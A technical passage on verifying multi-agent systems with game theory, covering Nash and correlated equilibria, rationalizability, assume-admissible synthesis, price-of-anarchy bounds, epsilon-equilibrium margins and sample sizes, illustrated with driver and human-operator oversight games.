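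Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, are always solvable. Let $u$ be the amount that player 1 receives from player 2, and let $(s_1,s_2)$ and $(t_1,t_2)$ be equilibria. Player 1 can't raise $u$ by deviating and player 2 can't lower it, so

$$u(s_1,s_2) \ge u(t_1,s_2) \ge u(t_1,t_2) \ge u(s_1,t_2) \ge u(s_1,s_2).$$

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Against $t_2$, player 1 can get at most $u(t_1,t_2)$, and against $s_1$, player 2 can't reduce the payment below $u(s_1,s_2)$. Both numbers equal $u(s_1,t_2)$, so $(s_1,t_2)$ is an equilibrium too.

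This result is useful for a defender and an attacker with exactly opposite interests. It doesn't help with colleagues who share a goal, such as the drivers in DRIVERS. Equilibria can be interchangeable in other games, but this may be of little use to a verifier. In another of Nash's examples, each player's choice affects only the other player's payoff, so every profile is an equilibrium and the universal check gives the same answer as ordinary model checking.

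If a game has only one equilibrium, no one can play their part of a different one, but the players still have to work out what it is. They can do so if it is the only profile left after repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies, meaning strategies that give a lower payoff than some alternative whatever the others do. As Nash points out, eliminating one player's strategies can make it possible to eliminate another's. For example, if operator 1's payoff for checking alone rises from 0 to 3.5, not checking becomes dominated for operator 1 and, once that strategy is eliminated, for operator 2 as well. Operator 1 doesn't need to know anything about operator 2, but operator 2 has to know operator 1's payoffs and trust operator 1 to act on them. Each further round requires another layer of such knowledge. If an employer raises the payoff for both operators, neither has to predict what the other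 will do.

A lack of coordination also can't make the property fail when only one person responds to an AI system with a fixed policy, because checking every equilibrium covers every best response that person might pick.

### What players have to know

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) examines how much players must know before equilibrium play follows. It starts by observing that if every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. To meet these conditions in DRIVERS, each driver would have to know which side the other will take, but strangers on an unmarked road don't know that.

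Their theorems concern players who are uncertain about each other. A player's conjecture is a probability distribution over what the others will do. If two players both know the payoffs, each other's rationality and each other's conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium describes the players' beliefs, and their actions may not match it. Suppose each driver thinks the other is equally likely to keep left or right, and both know this, so their conjectures form the mixed equilibrium. Each driver may still pick a side without randomising, and all four combinations are consistent with the theorem, including the two that end in a crash.

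With three or more players, the theorem needs stronger assumptions. The players must have a common prior, meaning their probability judgements differ only because they have different information. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge, so everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate this with a game that has just one equilibrium. Two players play matching pennies, while a third chooses between a certain payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. In equilibrium, the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and the third player takes the certain 2. "The third player takes the certain payoff" therefore passes the universal check, even when the check includes mixed strategies. But suppose the third player thinks the two coins are linked and match with probability 3/4. The bet is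 then worth 2.25, so a rational player takes it.

The paper gives an example where this happens even though the players share a common prior, everyone's rationality is common knowledge, and each player knows the others' conjectures. Adding any finite number of layers of "everyone knows that everyone knows" doesn't prevent it. A workplace supervisor might likewise believe that two operators' mistakes are linked because the operators had the same training, but in the model's only equilibrium, nobody holds such a belief.

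These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and people can also reach an equilibrium by accident. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that people sometimes know each other's conjectures. For example, a car buyer may know which statistics a salesperson has seen about how customers bargain, and so know what the salesperson expects. Published figures on how often operators check could work similarly. But if the figures show that operators check 75% of the time, each operator in OPERATORS is indifferent between checking and not checking, so the figures give no one a reason to choose one over the other.

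### Checking all rationalizable profiles

If the verifier assumes only that rationality is common knowledge, players may choose any rationalizable strategy, a concept Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced independently in 1984. To find these strategies, the verifier removes every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about what the others will do. The verifier then repeats this step, considering only beliefs in which the others use the remaining strategies, until there is nothing left to remove. Players can all reason correctly and still end up in any combination of the remaining strategies, called a rationalizable profile, because each may hold a different belief.

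In DRIVERS, keeping left is a best response to the belief that the other driver will keep left, and likewise for keeping right. All four profiles are therefore rationalizable, and "no crash" fails a universal check that covers them. In OPERATORS, checking and not checking are also each a best response to some belief, so "nobody checks alone" and "at least one operator checks" both fail. Ordinary model checking gives the same result in both games.

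Checking a property in every rationalizable profile is more useful when a violation would require somebody to act against their own interests. Suppose each operator has a third option, which is to skip the check and also switch off the AI system's log. This option has a payoff of 2, one less than just skipping the check, whatever the other operator does. No belief makes it a best response, so "the log stays on" holds in every rationalizable profile. Ordinary model checking would reject the property because somebody could switch the log off.

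### Methods that let people choose independently

*Assume-Admissible Synthesis* builds this kind of independence into the definition of a solution. Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015) consider turn-based games in which each player either achieves an objective or misses it. One strategy dominates another if it achieves the objective in every case where the other does and in at least one more. A strategy is admissible if no strategy dominates it. Under the assume-admissible rule, a solution gives each player an admissible strategy that achieves the player's objective against all admissible strategies of the others.

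The solutions under this rule form what Brenguier and colleagues call a rectangular set. Each player has a set of acceptable strategies, and any combination from these sets is a solution, so the players don't need to agree on anything further. If some of them switch to other admissible strategies, the rest still achieve their objectives. Brenguier and colleagues also prove that rational synthesis based on Nash or subgame-perfect equilibria lacks this property, even in its universal form.

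In the version of DRIVERS where driver 2 can see driver 1's choice, copying driver 1 always prevents a crash, so it dominates "keep right without looking". Copying is driver 2's only admissible strategy, so driver 1 can safely keep to either side. In the original game, where the drivers choose at the same time, both sides are admissible and neither is safe against both of the other driver's options. The rule therefore has no solution, which is the right answer for strangers with no signal or convention.

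Brenguier and colleagues also give an example in which a computer's task scheduler passes the universal test but would be useless in practice. A device driver, the program that controls a piece of hardware, keeps requesting two tasks and must not repeat a request until the scheduler grants it. The scheduler must grant the first task within three rounds and the second after exactly three, and never both at once. One scheduler strategy grants tasks only while the requests arrive in a fixed order and at fixed times. If the driver departs from this pattern even once, the scheduler never grants anything again.

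In every equilibrium response to this scheduler, the device driver follows the secret order the scheduler expects, because it can't achieve its own objective otherwise, and so the scheduler meets its specification. But the system would stop working if a programmer wrote a reasonable device driver without knowing that order. The assume-admissible solution is a scheduler that handles any reasonable sequence of requests. For instance, it grants the first task early when both requests arrive together, so that the two deadlines don't conflict.

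For a deployed AI system, a verifier can test whether the policy satisfies the property against every combination of admissible strategies. Unlike in the AI-fixed check, people don't need to know the policy, because whether a strategy is admissible depends on everything the other players, including the AI system, might do. Admissible strategies always exist in the class of games that Brenguier and colleagues study, so a pass can't be vacuous. Deciding whether an assume-admissible solution exists takes polynomial time when each player wants some set of states to recur forever. For a more general class of objectives about which states recur, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

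A property that passes under this rule can still fail in some Nash equilibrium. In a game from Nash's paper, two players get 1 each if both choose their first option and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second option is an equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing alone, but the second option is not admissible. So the property "both get 1" holds for all admissible strategies but not in every equilibrium. A verifier who uses the rule has to believe that people avoid the second option even when they are certain their choice makes no difference.

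*Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games* (Nakanishi, Takata and Seki, 2024) requires a property to hold in every profile that can occur when all players' rationality is common knowledge. The paper models a player's knowledge as the set of situations the player considers possible. A player is rational if no other strategy would do at least as well in all of these situations and better in at least one. The profiles to check include every Nash equilibrium, since the players could all know exactly what the others are doing, as well as other profiles that rational players could produce. This check is therefore at least as strict as the ordinary universal check over the same class of strategies.

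This notion of rationality removes profiles instead of strategies. It removes a profile if some player misses their objective in it but could have achieved it by switching to a strategy that never does worse in the other remaining profiles where the player uses the original strategy. In one-round DRIVERS, this removes nothing. A driver who crashed on the left would have avoided that crash by keeping right, but keeping right would have caused a crash against a driver who kept left. In the version where driver 2 can see driver 1's choice, the profile in which driver 1 keeps left and driver 2 keeps right without looking is removed, because copying driver 1 would have worked there and in every other profile, and "no crash" then passes the check.

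That pass depends on the assumption that what players know is true. If driver 2 is wrongly certain that driver 1 will keep right, driver 2 sees no benefit in looking. Nakanishi and colleagues leave false beliefs to future work. Their complexity results also cover only positional strategies, in which a player's move depends on the current state alone, so players can't react to how others behaved earlier. For these strategies, they place the check at or above the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that extends beyond NP and coNP. Their best algorithm may take exponential time even with an NP solver.

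### Behaviour that people learn

People who meet repeatedly may adjust to each other without knowing much about each other's reasoning. Two extensions of Nash equilibrium describe where such adjustment can lead. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a strategy profile at random and privately tells each player their part, and no one gains by disobeying after hearing it. The recommendations in Duffy and Feltovich's "very good" treatment did not meet this condition. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no one gains by committing to one fixed action before hearing the recommendation, instead of following the mediator. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

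Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, explains how coarse correlated equilibria arise without a mediator. A player's average regret over a sequence of rounds is the difference between the player's average payoff and what the best single action would have averaged against the same moves by the others. If every player's average regret goes to zero, the frequencies of the outcomes approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Several simple learning algorithms guarantee that the average regret of a player who uses them goes to zero.

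In DRIVERS, learning of this kind limits the number of crashes. Driver 2 uses one of the two sides in at least half of the rounds, and driver 1 could have passed safely in those rounds by always choosing that side. If driver 1 has no regret, the drivers must have passed safely at least half the time. So "crashes happen in at most half of the rounds" holds in every coarse correlated equilibrium, although "no crash" doesn't.

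For OPERATORS, let $b$ be the share of rounds in which both check, $n$ the share in which neither does, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ the shares in which operator 1 or operator 2 checks alone. Operator 1 would have got 3 by never checking and $4(b + x_2)$ by always checking. Having no regret therefore requires

$$b \ge 3x_1 \quad\text{and}\quad 3n \ge x_2,$$

and operator 2 needs the same with $x_1$ and $x_2$ exchanged. Lone checks can then fill at most 3/8 of the rounds, which is the same frequency as in the mixed equilibrium. This is slightly less than the two fifths that threats can sustain between operators who care about long-run averages. In that pattern, each operator averages 3 and would have got 3.2 by always checking against the same moves. Regret ignores that the other operator would have responded by never checking again. It also ignores how an adaptive AI system would have responded. And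 if neither operator ever checks, neither has any regret, so learning alone doesn't lead them to the safe equilibrium.

Players without regret can even keep using dominated strategies. Suppose both operators check in half of the rounds, and in the other half neither checks and operator 1 also switches off the log. Operator 1 averages $(4+2)/2 = 3$. Never checking would also have given 3, and always checking would have given 2, so operator 1 has no regret despite losing 1 each time it switches off the log. "The log stays on" can therefore fail when players learn this way, although it holds in every rationalizable profile. It also holds in every correlated equilibrium, because an operator told to switch off the log would do better to leave it on.

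### Extending a bound on the worst equilibrium

For properties about total cost, one proof can sometimes cover all of these equilibrium concepts. *Prices of Anarchy and Stability* (Hoefer, 2019) defines the price of anarchy as the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the cost of the best outcome a central planner could impose. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. An upper bound on the price of anarchy is a universal check on a cost property, and one on the price of stability is an existential check, provided an equilibrium exists.

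Roughgarden's argument starts from a condition called smoothness. Let $C_i(s)$ be player $i$'s cost in profile $s$, and $C(s)$ the sum over all players. A game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if, for all profiles $s$ and $s^*$,

$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s),$$

where $(s_i^*, s_{-i})$ means that player $i$ plays their part of $s^*$ while the others stay with $s$. Now let $s$ be a Nash equilibrium and $s^*$ an optimal profile. No player gains by switching to their part of $s^*$, so

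$$C(s) = \sum_i C_i(s) \le \sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s).$$

Rearranging gives $C(s) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\, C(s^*)$ when $\mu < 1$. The proof uses the equilibrium assumption only once for each player, to rule out a gain from switching to one fixed strategy. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains on average from such a switch, so the proof still works with expected costs.

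In a congestion game, players choose resources such as roads, and a resource costs each user more when more people use it. If the cost rises linearly with the number of users, smoothness follows from the inequality

$$y(z+1) \le \tfrac53 y^2 + \tfrac13 z^2,$$

which holds for all non-negative whole numbers. Here $y$ is the number of people who use a resource in the optimal profile and $z$ the number who use it in $s$. Someone who switches to the resource shares it with at most $z$ others, so at most $z+1$ people use it. Adding up over the resources gives $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$, and therefore a bound of $\frac{5/3}{2/3} = \frac52$. Neither the equilibria nor the average outcome of learning without regret can cost more than 2.5 times the optimum in the long run, and no proof can lower this bound for all such games.

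A verifier with access to logs can also apply the bound before people have finished learning. Roughgarden's proof shows that, over a finite number of rounds, the average cost is at most $\frac52 C(s^*)$ plus $\frac32$ times the sum of the players' average regrets. The logs record what people did, so if the modelled costs are right, the verifier can calculate these regrets without knowing which equilibrium anyone had in mind. If the AI system is one of the players, the sum includes its regret, which may be large if its policy is fixed. The verifier can leave out the AI system's regret by proving smoothness for the game among the people alone.

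Nadav and Roughgarden show in *The Limits of Smoothness* that these bounds apply to an even larger set of outcomes than the coarse correlated equilibria. But other bounds on the worst pure equilibrium don't extend beyond pure equilibria. In one of Roughgarden's examples, four players each choose one of six resources, and the cost of a resource is the number of people using it. In every pure equilibrium the players choose different resources and each has a cost of 1, which is optimal. In another equilibrium everyone chooses at random, and each player's expected cost is 1.5. For games of this type, with separate resources, the same options for everyone and linear costs, the best possible bound for pure equilibria is 4/3 of the optimal cost, which the random equilibrium exceeds.

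The property "nobody shares a resource" holds in every pure equilibrium of this game, but when everyone chooses at random, at least two players share a resource with probability 13/18, or about 72%. Roughgarden also describes a correlated equilibrium in which exactly two of the four players share a resource every time.

Smoothness bounds only expected or average cost, which is a serious limitation for safety. An average of 2.5 times the optimal cost over 1,000 rounds could consist of 999 optimal rounds and one round at 1,501 times the optimal cost. A verifier worried about a single catastrophe needs a property that holds in every run.

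### What the larger sets cost

Covering more kinds of behaviour makes a check harder to pass. A property that passes for one set of behaviours also passes for every subset, so a property that fails for one set also fails for any larger set that contains it. But the sets are not all nested, as the results for the example games show. A property passes if it holds for everything in the set, with probability 1 where chance is involved. For the claim about crash frequency, passing means that the probability of a crash is at most 1/2.

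| Behaviour covered | DRIVERS: no crash | DRIVERS: crash at most half the time | OPERATORS: nobody checks alone | OPERATORS with a third option: the log stays on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Nash equilibria | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| All Nash equilibria | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Correlated equilibria | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Coarse correlated equilibria | fail | pass | fail | fail |
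| Rationalizable profiles | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| All profiles | fail | fail | fail | fail |

A verifier who is unsure whether people reason carefully or learn from experience therefore can't assume that either model covers the other. Only a check of all profiles, which is ordinary model checking, covers both. It requires no assumptions about what people want or know, but it rejects any system that somebody could misuse, even if the misuse would leave that person worse off.

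## Allowing for near-equilibria: what the tolerance adds

A verifier can also widen the universal check gradually, from exact equilibria towards all profiles. Exact equilibria exclude profiles in which someone passes up a small gain, though real people often do this. The model's payoffs are also only estimates, so a profile that is nearly an equilibrium in the model may be an exact one in reality.

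A player's regret in a profile $\sigma$ is the most that player could gain by changing only their own strategy. The regret of the whole profile is the largest regret of any player:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(\sigma) = \sup_{\sigma_i'} u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma), \qquad \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma) = \max_i \mathrm{Reg}_i(\sigma).$$

Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $\sigma_{-i}$ is the other players' strategies. If the AI system's policy is fixed, the maximum is over the people only. A profile is an ε-equilibrium if its regret is at most the tolerance ε, and $NE_\varepsilon(M)$ is the set of all ε-equilibria of the model $M$.

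A profile with regret of at most 0.1 also has regret of at most 0.2, so raising the tolerance never removes a profile from $NE_\varepsilon(M)$. A higher tolerance therefore makes the universal check stricter and the existential check easier to pass. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the universal check covers exactly the Nash equilibria. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches the payoff range, the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the model, every profile qualifies and the universal check gives the same answer as ordinary model checking. A smaller tolerance can sometimes have the same effect. In one-round OPERATORS, the payoff range is 4, but no pure profile has regret above 3, the amount an operator who checks alone could gain by not checking.

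Allowing a tolerance ε changes the search for equilibrium runs only slightly. In the algorithm for long-run averages, each player's average has to reach $z_i - \varepsilon$ instead of the floor $z_i$. A universal check at tolerance ε can still be done by running an existential check on the negated property at the same ε and reversing the answer.

### The margin

The verifier can summarise the results for all tolerances in one number, the margin. It is the smallest regret of any profile that violates the property:

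$$m(\varphi) = \inf\,\{\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma) : \sigma \text{ violates } \varphi\}.$$

The universal check passes for every ε below the margin and fails for every ε above it. At the margin, it fails if some unsafe profile has exactly that regret. A positive margin doesn't rule out a vacuous pass, because if the model has no equilibrium, the margin is at least the smallest ε at which responses exist, even for the property "false".

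In a one-round game with pure strategies, the verifier can read the margin off the payoff table. In the version of OPERATORS where a player can skip the check and switch off the log for a payoff of 2, the violation of "the log stays on" that is closest to equilibrium occurs when the other operator doesn't check either. The operator who switches off the log could then gain 1 by leaving it on, so the margin is 1. In the original game, "nobody checks alone" has a margin of 3, and "at least one operator checks" has a margin of 0 because an equilibrium violates it.

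In repeated OPERATORS with long-run averages, lone checks can fill at most two fifths of the rounds in an exact equilibrium. At tolerance ε, each operator needs an average payoff of only $3-\varepsilon$, and the limit rises to $2(1+\varepsilon)/5$. This limit reaches one half at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, so the property "lone checks fill at most half of the rounds" has a margin of 0.25 per round. The property fails only if at least one operator accepts an average loss of at least 0.25 per round compared with never checking.

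### Errors in the estimated payoffs

The main reason to use a tolerance is that nobody knows the payoffs exactly. Let $u_i$ be the true payoffs and $\hat u_i$ the model's, and suppose they differ by at most $\delta$ for every player and profile. If $\sigma$ is an equilibrium of the true game, then for any other strategy $\sigma_i'$

$$\hat u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i}) - \hat u_i(\sigma) \;\le\; \big(u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})+\delta\big) - \big(u_i(\sigma)-\delta\big) \;\le\; 2\delta.$$

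The last step holds because player $i$ can't gain by deviating in the true game. Every true equilibrium is therefore a $2\delta$-equilibrium of the model, so a universal check of the model at tolerance $2\delta$ includes them all.

Both exact checks can mislead a verifier who does not allow for near-equilibria. Suppose two operators each choose between checking an output and relying on the other to check it. Each operator's payoff does not depend on what the other does.

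| | Checking pays | Relying pays | Only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.000 | 0.999 | both check |
| Truth | 0.998 | 1.000 | neither checks |

The property is that at least one operator checks. It holds in the model's only equilibrium, so it passes both the existential and the universal check. In reality, neither operator checks. The largest error in the model's payoffs is 0.002, so the verifier should have used a tolerance of 0.004. In the model, the profile in which neither operator checks has a regret of only 0.001, so it counts as a near-equilibrium at that tolerance, and the property correctly fails the universal check.

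*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) proves the $2\delta$ result for games given by a payoff table, with pure or mixed strategies. Bounding the payoff errors for pure profiles is enough, because a mixed profile's expected payoff is a weighted average of pure profiles' payoffs. The paper also limits how far a false alarm can be from equilibrium, by showing that every $2\delta$-equilibrium of the model is a $4\delta$-equilibrium of the true game. If a profile makes the check at tolerance $2\delta$ fail, no player could gain more than $4\delta$ in the true game by deviating from it.

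*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) shows that an exact equilibrium of the estimated game is a $2\delta$-equilibrium of the true one. This helps in judging a counterexample, but a universal pass needs the opposite direction, derived above, because the danger is that the search missed a true equilibrium.

Adding a tolerance to the existential check makes a failure more informative. If no $2\delta$-equilibrium of the model satisfies the property, then no equilibrium of the real game does either. If some $2\delta$-equilibrium of the model does satisfy it, that shows only that some safe profile is a $4\delta$-equilibrium of the real game.

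The margin, which is the smallest regret of any unsafe profile, changes gradually as the payoffs change, even though equilibria can appear and disappear. In the example, it falls from 0.001 in the model to 0 in reality. Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, prove that if payoffs change by at most $\delta$, a profile's regret changes by at most $2\delta$, and so does the smallest regret over any fixed set of profiles. An estimated margin above $2\delta$ therefore guarantees a positive true margin.

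Behaviour in the worst equilibrium, by contrast, can change sharply when payoffs change slightly. In the same example, changing each payoff by at most 0.002 reduces the number of operators who check in the worst equilibrium from two to zero. A verifier who wants to bound the worst true equilibrium should therefore look for the worst $2\delta$-equilibrium of the model.

All these results assume that the model accurately represents which profiles violate the property. A tolerance on payoffs doesn't correct errors in the model's predictions of what happens when people follow their strategies.

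### How much data this takes

When payoffs come from a simulator, the verifier can obtain $\delta$ statistically. Each run of the simulator on a strategy profile returns a noisy payoff for each player, and averaging these payoffs gives an estimated game. Empirical game-theoretic analysis is the field that studies such estimates. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) gives the link between true and approximate equilibria as one of the field's main reasons for estimating games accurately.

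Suppose each simulated payoff lies in a range of width $c$ and the game has $K$ payoffs to estimate, one for each combination of player and pure profile. Cousins and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can be from its expected value, to show that

$$N = \frac{c^2 \ln(2K/\eta)}{2\delta^2}$$

independent samples per profile are enough for all $K$ estimates to be within $\delta$ of the truth at once, with probability at least $1-\eta$.

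With the third option, OPERATORS has nine pure profiles, and therefore 18 payoffs, and a range of 4. If the estimated margin of "the log stays on" is 1, the verifier needs $\delta$ just under 0.5, which takes 211 samples per profile for 95% confidence. The game in the table has only eight payoffs, but its margin of 0.001 requires $\delta$ below 0.0005. Even if single observations vary over a range of only 1, the formula gives about 11.5 million samples per profile.

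Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance possible within the range. If the payoffs usually vary little, an alternative bound from Cousins and colleagues requires far fewer samples. With a known variance of 0.01, it reduces the number of samples from 11.5 million to about 470,000. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues also save samples by no longer sampling profiles once the estimates show that they can't be equilibria. In pure strategies, a verifier needs accurate payoffs only for the unsafe profiles and for those that differ from an unsafe profile in one player's strategy.

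More samples reduce noise but not bias. If the simulator includes the time an operator spends on a check but leaves out the fear of blame, its averages converge to the wrong payoffs, and the formula still gives a small $\delta$. Such omissions probably cause most of the error in a model of people's motives, so the verifier has to bound that error with other evidence, such as trials that vary the incentives and record when people change their behaviour.

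### When the margin is positive

In a finite game with mixed strategies, the margin is positive if the set of unsafe profiles is closed and contains no equilibrium. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members.

A mixed profile is a finite list of probabilities, so the set of all mixed profiles is closed and bounded. Regret is continuous on this set, because expected payoffs are polynomials in the probabilities and the best deviation is a maximum over finitely many pure strategies. A continuous function reaches its minimum on any non-empty closed and bounded set, so some unsafe profile has a regret equal to the margin. If the margin were 0, that profile would be an unsafe equilibrium, and by assumption there is none. If no profile is unsafe, the check passes at every tolerance.

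The unsafe set is not closed if the property is that something never happens. With mixed strategies, an operator who would otherwise only skip the check could also switch off the log with probability $q$, which lowers the operator's expected payoff by $q$. This profile violates the property "the log stays on" for every $q > 0$, but its regret can be arbitrarily small, so the margin is 0 even though the property holds in every equilibrium. In pure strategies, the margin was 1.

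The verifier can make the set of unsafe profiles closed by setting a threshold. Suppose a profile is unsafe if the log is switched off with probability at least 0.01. At that threshold, the larger of the two operators' losses is smallest when they share the risk equally, each switching off the log with probability $1-\sqrt{0.99}$. The margin is therefore about 0.005, which is about half of what one operator would have to give up alone.

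The argument can also fail when there are infinitely many strategies. In the case of the operator who always gains by reporting a fault a little later, no exact equilibrium violates the property "the operator reports within 1,000 rounds", but the property still has a margin of 0.

### Small margins in long games

Even in a finite game, the margin can be tiny. Suppose two operators review each other's work every day for 100 days. Each day, they simultaneously choose whether to report the other's shortcuts or stay silent. Each gets 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both report. If only one reports, that operator gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which silence is the cooperative choice. The employer wants the property "somebody reports on at least one day" to hold.

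The property holds in every exact equilibrium, because both operators report every day. Suppose instead that an operator is silent on some day, and consider the last day on which either is silent. On all later days both report and get 1. If the silent operator reported on that day instead, its payoff for the day would rise by 2 if the other is silent and by 1 if the other reports. By also reporting on every later day, it would still get at least 1 per day. The deviation would therefore raise its total payoff, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium.

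Now suppose each operator plans to stay silent until the other reports and to report every day after that, so neither ever reports. The best deviation is to report on the last day, which raises that day's payoff from 3 to 5. Reporting $k$ days before the end gains 2 that day but loses 2 on each of the $k$ remaining days. The regret is therefore 2 out of a total payoff of 300, or 0.02 per day. Any profile in which both are silent throughout offers the same gain on the last day, so the margin is exactly 0.02 per day.

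If the arrangement lasts $T$ days, the margin is $2/T$ per day. The universal check at a tolerance of 0.02 passes for up to 99 days and fails from 100 onwards, while the exact check passes for every length. A verifier who relies on the exact check would conclude that collusion is impossible, even though each operator would give up less than 1% of the total payoff by continuing to collude.

Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, made this point about firms that repeatedly choose their output, with a market price that depends on total output. If firms are satisfied with getting close to their best response, and the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms, then for any given length of time there is an approximate equilibrium in which a cartel survives that long. Similarly, the two operators could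 stay silent for the first 40 days and report on the remaining 60, and the most either could gain by deviating would again be 2. Radner also found that when the number of firms is large compared with the industry's lifetime, all the approximate equilibria are close to the competitive one.

### Goals that people either achieve or miss

If players only win or lose, each payoff is 1 or 0. With pure strategies and no chance in the model, a player's regret is also 1 or 0, because a deviation either turns a loss into a win or gains nothing. For any $\varepsilon$ below 1, the $\varepsilon$-equilibria are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ every profile qualifies. This applies to the parity and energy games of Brice and colleagues and to the goals users give to EVE. Repeating the check in these models with a tolerance of 0.1 does not test robustness, because it covers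 the same equilibria and must give the same result.

Small tolerances become meaningful again when outcomes involve chance or people use mixed strategies. Regret is then a difference between probabilities, so $\varepsilon = 0.05$ covers people who could raise their chance of success by up to five percentage points but don't. Replacing the goal with a graded payoff, such as how quickly somebody reaches it, also makes small tolerances meaningful.

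What the tolerance allows depends on the scale of the payoff. In their games about reaching a target, Brice and colleagues set the payoff to $1/(1+n)$ if a player gets there after $n$ steps and to 0 if the player never does. A tolerance of 0.01 allows a player who could arrive after 99 steps to never arrive, since the loss is exactly 0.01. Arriving after two steps instead of one lowers the payoff by $1/2 - 1/3$, about 0.17, so the tolerance doesn't allow it. A verifier who considers every lost step equally serious should measure payoffs in steps.

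### People who choose a nearly best response

When one person responds to a fixed policy $x$, the tolerance determines which responses the verifier has to consider. Let $BR_\varepsilon(x)$ be the set of responses that give the follower at most ε less than the best one. The payoff a leader can count on is

$$\min_{y \in BR_\varepsilon(x)} u_L(x,y),$$

and a robust planner chooses $x$ to make this number as large as possible. Pita, Jain and colleagues took this approach to human followers in *Robust Solutions to Stackelberg Games* (2010).

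The monitoring tool plants faults in a share $p$ of the outputs. The operator gains $10p-1$ by checking, and the designer gets $20-10p$ if the operator checks and $-10p$ otherwise. At $p = 0.11$, the operator gains only 0.1 by checking. If the operator must either always check or never check, the designer is guaranteed 18.9 for any tolerance below 0.1. At a tolerance of 0.1, the operator may never check, so the guarantee drops to $-1.1$. To ensure checking at a tolerance of 0.5, the designer has to plant faults in slightly more than 15% of the outputs, which lowers the designer's payoff to just under 18.5.

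A more realistic operator decides output by output and can skip some checks. A tolerance of 0.05 per output then allows the operator to skip half of the checks at $p = 0.11$, because the average loss is only $0.5 \times 0.1$. The designer's payoff falls to 8.9. If $g = 10p-1$ is the gain from checking, the operator can skip a share $0.05/g$ and the designer gets

$$20\left(1-\frac{0.05}{g}\right) - (1+g) = 19 - \frac{1}{g} - g.$$

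The designer's guaranteed payoff is largest at $g = 1$, where the designer plants faults at a rate of 20% and gets at least 17. Compared with $p = 0.11$, this policy gives the designer 0.9 less when the operator is perfectly diligent and 8.1 more when the operator is as careless as the tolerance allows.

### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance has to cover both errors in the payoffs and people's own carelessness, and the two add up. If player $i$ may forgo real gains of up to $r_i$, and the model's payoffs for that player are within $\delta_i$ of the truth, the verifier needs

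$$\varepsilon_i = r_i + 2\delta_i.$$

The proof is the same as before, with $r_i$ added to the last step. Suppose operators ignore gains of less than 0.2 and the payoffs are accurate to within 0.1. The tolerance should then be 0.4. The claim "the log stays on" passes comfortably, because its margin in pure strategies is 1.

A tolerance is an amount of payoff, so it has meaning only relative to the payoff scale. If the verifier expresses all payoffs in cents instead of dollars, ε must be multiplied by 100. Using a single ε for everyone also assumes that the players' scales are comparable. If one player's payoffs are in hours and another's are in dollars, separate tolerances avoid this problem.

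In repeated games the verifier also has to choose between a tolerance per round and one for the whole game. Two silent operators forgo 0.02 per day averaged over all 100 days, but on the last morning, with one day left, the average is 2. A check of approximate subgame-perfect equilibria that averages over the remaining days would therefore rule out their silence at a tolerance of 0.02, while a check that limits the total remaining loss to 2 would allow it. The limit on the total fits a person who won't break a long-standing arrangement for a small one-off gain, and the limit on the average fits a person who reconsiders every morning.

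The evidence for $r_i$ should come from behaviour, for example a trial that raises the reward for checking in small steps until operators respond. The verifier should also fix the tolerance before computing the margin. Otherwise, a developer who sees a margin of 0.03 could easily find a reason to call 0.02 a realistic tolerance.

In their achaotic check, Brice and colleagues use the smallest tolerance at which responses exist. This may be far too small to cover estimation errors or careless people, so it is no substitute for a tolerance chosen to cover them.

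### Mistakes the tolerance does not cover

With mixed strategies, a small tolerance allows for rare mistakes. If each operator in OPERATORS independently forgets to check 1% of the time, each could gain only 0.0096 by never forgetting. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore covers this profile, in which both operators miss the same output once in 10,000 rounds on average. A strategy profile treats the players' random choices as independent, so the tolerance doesn't cover an alarm that distracts both operators at once, which could make them miss the same 1% of outputs.

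Mistakes that are frequent or lose a lot of payoff also fall outside a small tolerance. An operator who misreads the rota and checks alone in every round loses 3 each time. In the one-round game, any tolerance below 3 excludes that profile, although such a misunderstanding is easy to imagine. An operator may also do something that isn't in the model, such as sharing a password, and no value of ε covers that.

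A property with a large margin can still fail when players don't coordinate. In DRIVERS, each driver in a crash could gain 1, the full payoff range, by changing sides. If the drivers use pure strategies, "no crash" therefore has the largest margin possible in that game. Two strangers with different habits can still crash, because regret measures what a driver could gain given what the other does, and neither driver knows that in advance.

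### Uncertainty about what happens next

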